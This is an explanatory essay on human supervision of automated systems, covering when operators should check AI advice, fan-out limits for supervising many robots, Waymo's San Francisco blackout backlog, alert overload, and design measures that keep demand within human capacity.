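Whether an operator should check AI advice or simply accept it depends on how often the advice is right, how many errors a check would catch, and how likely the check is to make the operator act too late. Suppose that a check catches six in ten wrong recommendations, that the operator then finds the right action, and that acting too late is as harmful as acting wrongly. If the advice is right 90% of the time, accepting all of it leads to harm in 10 cases out of 100. Checking all of it reduces this to 4 if the operator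 still always acts in time. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the operator act too late in fewer than about 6% of cases.

| Advice that is right | Checking is better if it makes the operator too late in fewer than |
|---|---|
| 75% | 17% of cases |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

If a hurried check catches only four errors in ten, the limit for 90% reliable advice falls to about 4%. Swaroop and colleagues' participants did about that well under time pressure when they saw the advice first. They departed from bad advice 41% of the time, though the answer they chose instead was not always better.

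Operators can therefore reasonably accept advice unchecked when the process is fast, the aid has a good record with this kind of fault, and a wrong action would do little harm or could be undone. It is reasonable to check the advice when there is time, the action is irreversible, or the situation is unfamiliar. An aid's record is weak evidence of how well it will handle a fault it has never encountered, and the icing experiment suggests that following wrong advice does the most harm in such cases. If the process is fast and the fault is unfamiliar, neither accepting the advice unchecked nor taking time to check it is safe. The best action may then be to slow the process, if possible, for example by reducing a plant's output.

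Sometimes an operator can act first and check afterwards. In the example with a 25-second check, correct advice then takes effect 25 seconds sooner. If the advice is wrong, the operator starts to correct the mistake only five seconds later than if they had checked first. This works for an action such as reducing power, but not for one such as shutting down an engine that the crew cannot restart.

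A check also has to use evidence the aid did not rely on. On the 737 MAX, one false sensor reading triggered both the automatic nose-down movements and several misleading alerts. An operator who checks advice against a display fed by the same faulty sensor will find the two agree. One reading from an independent instrument could be quicker to check and more useful than the aid's whole explanation.

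Operators may have even less time to check advice as AI agents, which carry out series of actions towards a goal, take on more of the work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites a US programme, launched in June 2026, in which agents continuously scan military data and present options to commanders. Richard and colleagues argue that such agents leave less time to intervene, add to the work of supervision, and make it harder for operators to keep an accurate idea of how the system behaves. They reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess how to test whether people can supervise these agents, because that would require experiments with operators. To address the checking dilemma, such experiments would need to record how often operators catch wrong advice in a changing situation, and how often checking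 makes them act too late.

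## One operator responsible for many autonomous machines

The aids in the icing and medicine experiments helped people who were working on one problem at a time. Robotaxi companies, armed forces and software firms want one person to supervise many machines, since a machine that mostly works alone leaves its supervisor time to help other machines. Fan-out is the number of autonomous machines that one operator can serve.

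### Calculating fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for 9.5 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. Fan-out is 570/30 + 1 = 20. Each robot takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time in every ten minutes, so 20 robots take up all ten minutes.

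Anything that lengthens neglect time improves the formula's result, even if it doesn't improve the robot. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. The operator could neglect it for longer if it could find its way around the tree, but also if it drove more slowly and got less done.

Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into a command. With more robots, choosing takes longer and the operator has had more time to forget what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining this context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If this lengthened each interaction in the example from 30 seconds to 45, fan-out would fall from 20 to 13.

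### Adding waiting time

A robot that needs help may also have to wait for it. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to interaction time in the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

For the delivery robots, the number falls quickly:

| Average wait for help | Fan-out, in whole robots |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 30 s | 10 |
| 60 s | 7 |
| 120 s | 4 |

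In Cummings and Mitchell's 12-participant simulation, drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue for the participant's attention, and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed a problem. In the busier sessions, including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the participants. The reduction was 36% even when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

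Participants struggled most with the version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but the result is another case of helpful information taking attention from the main task.

The revised formula probably sets the limit on robots too low when requests queue. It adds each robot's waiting time to its interaction time, but the operator is handling another robot during that wait, so some of the operator's time is counted twice. A queueing calculation for a fixed number of robots avoids this double counting. If the robots' running times and the operator's handling times are exponentially distributed, an operator with ten delivery robots is busy 48% of the time and each request waits 21 seconds on average. With 20 robots, the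 operator is busy 87% of the time and the average wait is 93 seconds. For the same 93-second wait, the revised formula gives a limit of only five robots.

Whether 20 robots are too many therefore depends on what happens while a robot waits. A robot surveying a field can stand still for 93 seconds without harm, but a car that stops in a traffic lane for that long blocks the traffic behind it.

### Supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles

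Cummings and Guerlain tested fan-out directly in the experiment that is one source of the 70% rule. In it, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants redirected them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three objective measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies of air traffic controllers, who performed worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11.

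Because the experiment tested only three numbers of machines, it cannot show where between 12 and 16 performance started to fall. Its result also does not carry over easily to other machines. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed similar studies in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. They found estimates that one operator could control two drones when handling both navigation and sensors, five on a mission against air defences, and eight munitions that would coordinate their own search. They doubted that these figures were comparable, since the studies differed in what they counted as control and how much they automated.

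The estimate of five also depended on tempo. Operators did well with any of the decision aids when little was happening, but their performance fell when demands rose. Fan-out therefore depends partly on the surroundings, and an operator who can easily supervise a fleet one day can be unable to supervise the same fleet on another.

### When machines ask for help together

Cummings and Mitchell state that their calculation is for independent vehicles. The staffing of a large fleet depends on this assumption. Requests for help spread out over time if each machine gets into difficulty for its own reasons, but many arrive at once if the machines share a cause, such as a storm, a failed network or a faulty software update.

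In the example with 20 delivery robots, the average wait was 93 seconds. If snow stopped all 20 at once, the operator would need ten minutes to help them all. The average wait would be 4 minutes 45 seconds and the last robot would wait nine and a half minutes, assuming none stopped again in the meantime.

Assuming that requests are independent also makes large fleets appear to need few operators per vehicle. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour on average, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. The company then receives an average of 50 requests a minute, and if the requests are independent, the number rarely exceeds 75. Twenty-five operators can answer 75 requests a minute, so they are enough for nearly every minute of an ordinary month. A small fleet needs more operators per vehicle because its number of requests varies more relative to the average.

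Pooling doesn't help when a single cause leads many vehicles to request help at once. If 500 of the vehicles request help in the same minute, the 25 people need about 15 minutes to clear the backlog, because requests from the other 2,500 vehicles keep arriving at the usual rate. The 500 extra requests raise the month's total by only about 0.02%, so a manager who planned staffing from monthly averages would not anticipate the backlog.

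Software that directs the operator's attention can fail for the same reason. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security system that shows a guard the cameras with the most movement. In a windstorm it would keep showing the trees in the car park.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A blackout in San Francisco led many of Waymo's robotaxis to ask for help at once. On a Saturday afternoon, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of the city and put out traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

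The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and says they worked in smaller outages. Requests in a blackout increase with both the number of cars and the number of dark traffic signals, so a rule that was harmless in a small fleet could overload the assistants of a large one.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reconstructs the evening from messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive. At 4 p.m. Waymo told a newspaper that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie texted the chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. but apparently did not tell the mayor right away. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that the locations Lurie had reported were clear and that all cars had pulled over or were returning to base. The service resumed the next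 day.

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials citing Waymo's data counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Together these stops lasted at least 53 hours. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* refers instead to more than 1,500 robotaxis, which is unlikely because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800. Some cars must therefore have stopped more than once.

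Cars had to be retrieved by hand at least 63 times, according to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) hearing summary. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative had told the state regulator that cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", which is consistent with the city's count.

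Emergency staff who wanted a car moved had to call a special Waymo line. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed answers on this line. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an American magazine's investigation, reports that the calls took nearly three hours in all, on a day when emergency calls to the city rose by 40%. Waymo's saturation therefore added work for city dispatchers who were already busy.

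Waymo apologised and said it can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so cars no longer need to contact an assistant at each dark signal. It said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritising problems. But its representatives declined to tell the hearing how long the stopped cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote assistants it had for its fleet, or when it would be able to respond faster.

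Observers disagreed about what had failed. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Mary Cummings, who worked on the missile and drone experiments, called for regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Software and staffing are hard to separate because the number of assistants Waymo needed depended on how readily its cars requested help.

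### How many requests would saturate Waymo's assistants?

In February 2026, two months after the blackout, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. It has not disclosed how many were on duty on the night of the blackout, when it had a somewhat smaller fleet of more than 2,500. Nor has it published how long a request takes. If one takes 20 seconds, which is purely an assumption, an assistant can answer three a minute and 70 can answer 210. The 3,000 vehicles would reach that rate if each asked once every 14 minutes. The result depends heavily on the assumed time:

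| Assumed time per request | Requests that saturate 70 assistants | Interval between requests from each vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 420 a minute | 7 min |
| 20 s | 210 a minute | 14 min |
| 60 s | 70 a minute | 43 min |
| 120 s | 35 a minute | 86 min |

These rates are upper limits, because the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, and because waits become long well before everyone is busy all the time.

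The blackout provides a rough check on the 20 seconds. If all 7,000 crossings had come with a request, and all had fallen within the two hours before the service paused, the assistants would have received 58 requests a minute. At 20 seconds each, those requests would have occupied about 20 people, so a staff of 70 should have kept up. Each request would have had to take 72 seconds to saturate 70 assistants who did nothing else.

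So at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong for that night. Far fewer assistants may have been available to San Francisco, or each request may have taken much longer than usual in a jammed, dark junction. Many requests may also have arrived at once, or stuck cars may have sent repeated requests.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that sorting and assigning excess requests badly could also make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival might clear a car that another is still blocking, and the blocked car would soon need help again. Deciding which car to free first would do more to solve this problem than hiring more assistants.

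The backlog explanation comes from Waymo itself, though the long waits on the emergency line make it plausible. Outsiders cannot check the details because Waymo, like its competitors, does not disclose how often assistants step in. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office obtained figures on transmission delay, which averaged 150 milliseconds one way for Waymo's American assistants and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, who make up half the total. These delays may matter for a moving car, but they are far shorter than a wait of minutes for an assistant to become free.

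Faster answers could still be wrong. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. An assistant with a long queue has less time to look at the scene, and the assistant's answer may be the only check on the car's decision.

### Security alerts

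Security analysts also face more requests than they can answer, and they cope by checking selectively. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. At one minute per alert, that would be about 75 hours of work a day. Vectra AI, which published the survey, sells security products meant to reduce this load, so the survey figures may be too high.

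Conklin and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2025 which found that analysts learn to ignore types of alert that are usually caused by harmless local activity. This is a sensible way to save time, but it helps an intruder whose activity resembles the harmless kind. Another 2025 study followed analysts in a working security centre over time and found that they used language models to make sense of events and gather context rather than to reach final decisions.

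Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand nodes while also tracking other vessels and planning the use of weapons. Real intrusions appear in the same list as expired virus definitions and printer updates, and some alerts never clear. AI now adds written reasoning for each alert, which the technician is supposed to review. Conklin and colleagues argue that the submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby, could show when the technician is too busy to review that reasoning properly. They call this an untested hypothesis, and they did not themselves observe anyone checking alerts.

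In the technician's case, too, the same situation raises both workload and risk. A crowded, shallow passage keeps a submarine's technician busy with navigation and weapons, and an intrusion would do the most damage there. A system that ranked alerts only by confidence would send as many alerts there as on a quiet day.

### Supervising software agents

These 2026 papers contain even less direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents. Richard and colleagues argue that agents which delegate work to other agents increase the pace and scale of activity, so a failure has consequences sooner. This claim and Hochstein's prediction that repair agents will eventually make an outage worse are both arguments about how such systems behave, not measurements of how people cope with them.

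Older military evidence suggests that the checks may fail. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a simulation in which people approved or rejected plans proposed by up to eight combat drones. The plans were usually correct, and participants got used to accepting them automatically, so at higher levels of automation the drones destroyed more things that were not targets. In the Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto its decisions. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Confusing displays and poor training contributed to the errors, along with the lack of time.

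Software agents may also be less independent of one another than vehicles are. Richard and colleagues point out that agents inherit the limitations of the AI model they run on, so agents with the same model may well make the same mistake. Suppose agents handle 1,000 cases a day and a supervisor has time to check 100, chosen at random. If ten unrelated cases are wrong, the supervisor will find one on average. If a shared fault makes 200 cases wrong, the supervisor will find about 20 and almost certainly notice a problem.

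A supervisor who checks only the cases that agents flag as uncertain could miss a shared fault if the agents are confident in their mistake. Conklin and colleagues therefore propose that people also regularly review some cases the system would normally handle alone. Once the fault is found, correcting the 200 cases at three minutes each would give the supervisor ten hours of extra work while other cases keep arriving.

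### Does better autonomy solve the problem?

As machines improve, they will probably make fewer ordinary requests for help, so one person will be able to serve more of them. But saturation during a blackout depends on how many machines request help at the same time.

Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, each of which sends one help request an hour on a normal day and one every five minutes in a blackout. At 20 seconds per request, the company needs the equivalent of four to five assistants on a normal day and 53 in a blackout. To be safe, it employs 22, about five times the normal need. Better software then eliminates 90% of the ordinary requests but makes no difference in a blackout. If the company still staffs for five times the normal need, it now employs three people, although a blackout still requires 53. The better software has made the fleet cheaper to run but left the company much less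 prepared for a blackout.

A company could instead keep all 22 assistants and use the improvement to expand its fleet. But if it put ten times as many cars in the same city, it would need 530 assistants during a blackout.

Better autonomy helps if it deals with the shared cause of the requests. For example, if Waymo's instruction to its fleet about regional outages means that cars no longer have to ask for help at dark signals, the next blackout should produce far fewer requests. But this works only for events that developers foresaw, and the events that stop a whole fleet are often ones for which nobody prepared it. A fleet-wide instruction also creates a new shared cause of problems, because if it is wrong for a certain kind of junction, every car may make the same mistake there, whereas an assistant who gives bad advice misleads one car at a time.

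The next shared problem came on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets and at least two Waymo cars got stuck, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. This seems to have gone much better than the blackout, but the company would get no forecast of a substation fire.

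The robotaxis were only partly responsible for San Francisco's traffic jam. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark traffic signals, which also delayed human drivers. But human drivers could decide for themselves when to cross, while many of the robotaxis depended on the same group of assistants. To judge whether better autonomy is reducing that dependence, a regulator would need to know both the average and the highest number of requests per minute, and whether the peak is falling as fast as the average.

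## Designs that keep demand within human capacity

A company whose remote assistants cannot keep up can hire more of them, but designers can also slow the process, shorten the work, move it to a quieter time or let a machine act first. In the earlier example of a growing disturbance with a τ of 20 seconds, people had 60 seconds and needed 90. Several changes would alter those two numbers:

| Change | Time available | Time required |
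|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 90 s |
| Alarm at 2.5% of the safety margin instead of 5% | 74 s | 90 s |
| Diagnosis in 20 seconds instead of 40 | 60 s | 70 s |
| Both of these | 74 s | 70 s |
| Process half as fast (τ of 40 s) | 120 s | 90 to 110 s |
| Automatic action at the alarm | 60 s | 20 s |

The earlier alarm and the quicker diagnosis together give the operator just enough time, but neither is enough alone. Slowing the process is enough by itself, even if the process then also responds half as fast to the correction. Automatic action leaves the widest margin, provided that it is the right action. The table applies to an operator with nothing else to do, so a busy operator would also need help or fewer other tasks.

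### Slower processes and safe states

Designers can slow many processes by increasing the volume that must be heated, filled or drained. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators held so little water that they boiled dry less than two minutes after the pumps stopped. The steam generators in most other American reactors of that general type held more water and would have taken considerably longer to boil dry. However, larger vessels cost more, and holding more of a dangerous chemical makes the worst possible accident bigger. Operators can also slow a process by cutting the plant's output, but they then lose production even when nothing was wrong.

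A safe state is a condition in which a system can stay without anyone acting. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants*, tells staff to bring their plant to a safe state without delay if they do not understand its condition. This saves the time needed for diagnosis, because staff only have to recognise that they do not know what is happening.

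Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a ventilator must keep running while a patient depends on it. A shut-down reactor still needs cooling. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane protects its passengers but may block an ambulance. In the Iberian blackout, each power plant that disconnected made the problem worse for the rest of the grid. A designer therefore has to consider how long a stopped system stays safe and what happens if many machines stop together.

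### Nuclear rules on response time

Nuclear regulators give operators time to respond by not letting designers rely on operator action at the start of an emergency. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to guide its inspectors, calls for automatic systems to handle any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Designers may count on an operator's action in the plant's safety case only after those 30 minutes.

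The 30 minutes start when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. If operators are ready to act after 12 minutes and the action takes five, the safety case must still assume that they finish after 35 minutes. If they need 40 minutes to get ready, it must assume 45. When the control room sends someone to work elsewhere in the plant, communication and travel time are added to the 30 minutes. The association of Western European nuclear regulators instead counts from the fault, which leaves operators less time if the indication comes late.

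Operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, or restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from disabling a system that is working correctly while it is still needed. This is meant to prevent mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency water within five minutes. The same protection would be dangerous on an aircraft like the 737 MAX, where a false reading triggered the automatic action and the pilots had to be able to switch it off.

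ONR acknowledges that the 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event starts, when they face stress and many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure is therefore a margin for designers, and slightly more than 30 minutes is not necessarily enough time for operators to respond safely. The figure applies only to faults that the plant is designed to withstand. For severe accidents, ONR accepts realistic estimates of response times but advises considerable caution.

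The American counterpart is the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its 1994 edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set minimum response times for use in reactor design. The evidence for it was also thin. An early report in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that the draft criteria noted the lack of an adequate database. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) reports that in 1995 the NRC's advisers warned against using the standard to decide which actions to automate, because they could not review its technical basis. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times for a plant's manual actions.

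A plant's plans can also rely on time that operators may not have. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a 1995 test at the Prairie Island plant, which showed that an emergency intake could not supply as much cooling water after an earthquake as the design required. The company planned for operators to shut off less important uses of the water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour after one. The NRC had never evaluated that assumption and took enforcement action.

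### Earlier warning and shorter tasks

An alarm can warn operators earlier, without being more sensitive, if it monitors the controller's corrections instead of the variable the controller is holding steady. In the earlier example of a leaking tank, the controller kept the level constant for half an hour by refilling the tank faster and faster, so an alarm on the level would sound only after that. An alarm on the refill rate, set at a third of the maximum, would sound after ten minutes and give the operator 20 more before the level began to fall. However, it would also sound when the plant had an ordinary reason to use more liquid.

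Machines can shorten an operator's response by doing the routine parts. Reitsma (2025), in *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, estimated that a computer could carry out 39% of the items on an airliner's checklists. In an experiment, pilots could review the steps and then start them with one command, which cut the time checklists took by about as much as expected. The pilots' decisions were no worse than with the existing system, but with both systems they made decisions without fully understanding some of the hazards.

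Reitsma then tested displays that showed how faults and weather restricted the aircraft's possible routes and airports. The 32 airline pilots made better-informed decisions, but not necessarily faster ones. Some avoided areas or airports because of their colour on the map, without fully understanding why. Reitsma recommends training pilots to check the information, but warns that checking could use up the time saved by the automated checklists.

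### Messages that wait

Some messages can wait until the operator has finished a task. Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan (2006) compared interruptions in the middle of computer tasks with the same interruptions between tasks. Those in the middle made the main tasks take 3% to 27% longer, doubled the number of errors, and annoyed participants 31% to 106% more. Delivering the interruptions between tasks therefore saved time without removing any information.

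The best moment to interrupt an operator depends on how urgent the message is. Daniel McFarlane (2002) had 36 people play a game that needed constant attention while a second task kept interrupting them. The interruptions came immediately, at fixed times, when the computer estimated that the player was less busy, or when the player chose to accept them. Letting players choose generally worked best, except where small delays in handling the interruption mattered. An operator in a cascade may have no quiet moment to choose, and the problem may get worse while they finish what they are doing, which does not happen with office tasks and games.

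A system that holds messages must account for how long each can wait. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes and the response takes three, the message can wait seven minutes at most. Held messages also pile up, and twelve that take 30 seconds each give the operator six minutes of work when they appear together. Airliners limit this problem by holding back many minor warnings only for short periods, such as take-off and landing, when a distraction could be more dangerous than the delay. Holding back warnings is a form of alarm suppression, so it can also hide one that the crew needs.

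### Automation that takes over at high workload

Adaptive automation takes over a task when the operator is busy and gives it back later. In theory, it reduces peak workload without leaving the operator idle and out of practice the rest of the time. The machine has to detect high workload from the number of events, the operator's performance or physiological signals.

Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser (2009) tested automated help with people who supervised several unmanned vehicles. In some trials participants had no help, in others software always identified targets for them, and in a third set the software switched on only when they had been missing changes on a map. Both kinds of help reduced workload and improved awareness of the situation compared with no help. Help that switched on only when needed reduced workload more than constant help, and participants noticed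 more changes on the map with it. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007) found that help triggered by physiological signs of overload improved performance more than help given at random times, which suggests that the timing mattered as well as the help itself.

Switching a task between operator and computer can also do harm. Stephen Scallen, Peter Hancock and Jacqueline Duley (1995) had pilots perform several tasks while one of them, keeping a marker on target, passed between pilot and computer every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They concluded that very short cycles disrupted performance. Operators have to notice each switch, remember which tasks are theirs, and find out what has happened to a task after they take it back.

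Handing a task to the machine saves the operator time only if the machine keeps it long enough to make up for the time spent switching. Suppose the task takes up a fifth of the operator's time, and handing it over and taking it back each take 15 seconds. The machine has to keep the task for two and a half minutes before the operator saves any time. If it returns the task after one minute, the operator has spent 30 seconds to save 12.

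Designers can make tasks switch less often between operator and machine by setting separate thresholds for each direction, as they do to stop an alarm from chattering. The machine might take a task when the operator is busy 85% of the time and offer it back only when that falls below 50%. However, the operator then knows less about the task when it returns. It is also safer to let the operator decide when to take the task back, because a machine that returns a task it can no longer handle does so late and at the worst time.

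### Reserve staff and the cost of briefing them

Spare staff are the simplest protection against a burst of work, but a company has to pay them even when there is little work. On-call staff cost less because they do other work until someone needs them, but they then have to catch up with an event that has already started.

Shuttle mission control reduced this delay by having people prepare before anything went wrong. Woods and Patterson describe their earlier study there, in which on-call controllers worked to understand the mission beforehand so that they could join more effectively in an emergency. Controllers coming in from off duty could also catch up by listening to the shared voice channels. On-call controllers spent time following missions even when nobody ended up needing them.

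An expert who takes five minutes to arrive and ten to catch up will be ready three minutes after a 12-minute emergency ends. If the expert already knows the background and needs only two minutes to catch up, five minutes remain to work on the problem.

Software companies often have less time and a more scattered team. *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) describes an outage in which five engineers were checking logs and displays within about a minute of the first report. In under seven minutes the team had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes it had ten members, had contacted the support teams of three other services, and was in touch with a user channel of 4,700 people.

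Each newcomer makes work for the people already responding. Someone has to work out what skills are missing, find out who is available, contact them, wait, prepare a summary and give them access to the right tools. Newcomers to a chat channel have to scroll through a long list of messages or interrupt someone to learn which explanations the team is still considering. Maguire found that engineers repeatedly set up side channels where they could work undisturbed. This helped them concentrate but left everyone else uninformed. Managers often treated the side channels afterwards as a breach of procedure, but Maguire thinks managers should support these channels and keep them connected to the main response.

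Many companies appoint an incident commander to coordinate the response. Maguire argues that this works in slower, more predictable incidents, but that the commander becomes a bottleneck when demands escalate. The limit resembles fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control. If the commander spends four minutes in every ten following the incident, and each responder needs one minute of the commander's attention in that time, the commander can coordinate six people. A team of ten would then need two coordinators, who would also have to coordinate with each other.

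Maguire's article draws on observed incidents and earlier research. It gives no measurements of the time briefings took or saved, and its comparison with mission control is not controlled, since NASA could plan its missions months ahead. The evidence is good enough to show that getting help takes time. A company would have to time its own incidents to find out when getting help takes more time than it saves.

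### Finding overload before deployment

Designers often test a new aid on a textbook fault, the case least likely to show them that it adds to the workload. Woods and Patterson say that such problems are easy to see once people use a prototype in the right scenarios. An escalating test might start with one failure, add a misleading reading a minute later, and then have a colleague call with a question. The testers would record when tasks arrive, which ones people drop, and how long people take to recover.

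A test can still leave out the hardest case. In 1996 the Salem nuclear plant changed its procedure for switching the emergency cooling to a new source of water after a leak. The company assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes after a small leak. It tested crews, but its simulator could not reproduce the case that left them least time, in which one valve failed to close automatically. According to the NRC, the company also failed to allow for plausible mistakes, so it had not justified the shorter time. For manual actions during fires, NRC guidance calls for timed demonstrations in which people carry out the actions as far as possible.

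Researchers can simulate the work a system would require before the system exists. *Evaluating Envisioned Air Mobility Architectures Using Computational Simulations of Work* (Paladugu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) does this for urban air mobility, a plan for short, low-altitude flights around cities. CSEL, a laboratory at Ohio State University, published a fuller version in 2025.

The model lists every action that people and machines have to perform. Each action has a duration, a person or machine that performs it, and information that it uses and changes. It starts either after another action or in response to an event, such as an aircraft nearing its landing site. The simulated aircraft keep moving under simplified laws of motion during these actions, so the model can show what each person has to do at each moment and how far the aircraft have flown by the time that person finishes.

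The 2025 study simulated five aircraft near Dallas, three with pilots on board and two flown remotely. One remotely flown aircraft lost the radio link to its pilot. Twenty seconds after detecting the loss, it automatically started a stored plan, either to keep to its route or to divert to another landing site. The remote pilot had to confirm the loss and alert the traffic service, which warned everyone else. The other aircraft only watched for conflicts in some versions and negotiated new routes in others.

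When an aircraft that nobody could control diverted and others responded, one of them was given a new route based on its position at the start of the negotiation. By the time the negotiation ended, that aircraft had flown past the point where it was supposed to hold. It then arrived at its landing site too close to another aircraft and had to break off its approach. Work also became more concentrated, with at least seven peaks in the number of tasks facing participants. When everyone kept to their routes, there was less work, but the uncontrolled aircraft stayed in the air longer.

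The researchers then moved the link loss to 420 seconds into the scenario, just before the aircraft had to choose a landing site. The aircraft turned and started its landing while its pilot was still confirming the loss. Staff at the landing site learned of the problem only when the aircraft arrived, and another aircraft was already on approach. The automation acted soon enough for the aircraft but left too little time for the people who had to clear its way. Waiting longer would give them more time, but the aircraft could then pass the last point at which it could safely divert.

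The simulation assumed "perfect" agents who start every task as soon as it arrives, do any number of tasks at once and make no mistakes. If three 30-second tasks arrive together, a perfect agent finishes them all after 30 seconds, whereas a person who does them in turn finishes the last after 90. The model therefore leaves out queues, errors and the time lost in switching between tasks. It also leaves out the ways people cope, such as warning a landing site by phone before confirming every detail. The task durations were experts' best guesses. Counting peaks also does not show whether any of them exceeded what a person could do.

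A design that falls behind even with perfect simulated agents probably needs changing, unless people could take a shortcut that the model omits. A design might also keep up in the model but fail with real people. Researchers could make the model more realistic by limiting each simulated person to one task at a time and varying how long tasks take. They could then test the worst cases with people in a simulator.

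### Should a machine decide when people cannot?

If the time required exceeds the time available even after all these changes, the person nominally in charge cannot prevent the harm. This is the argument for letting the machine act alone, and engineers have accepted it for reactor shutdown and many other kinds of protection. Requiring human approval in such cases adds delay and may put the blame on someone who had no real chance to act, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Elish has called a "moral crumple zone".

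In *Item B-17*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the costs and benefits of automating more operator actions at 143 plants. It assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. On those figures, the automation would have cost $72 million and avoided 7,800 person-rem of public radiation exposure, or about $9,200 per person-rem. The NRC warned that a more detailed analysis could change this ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. It eventually closed the issue without a new requirement because operators' training, simulators and procedures had improved.

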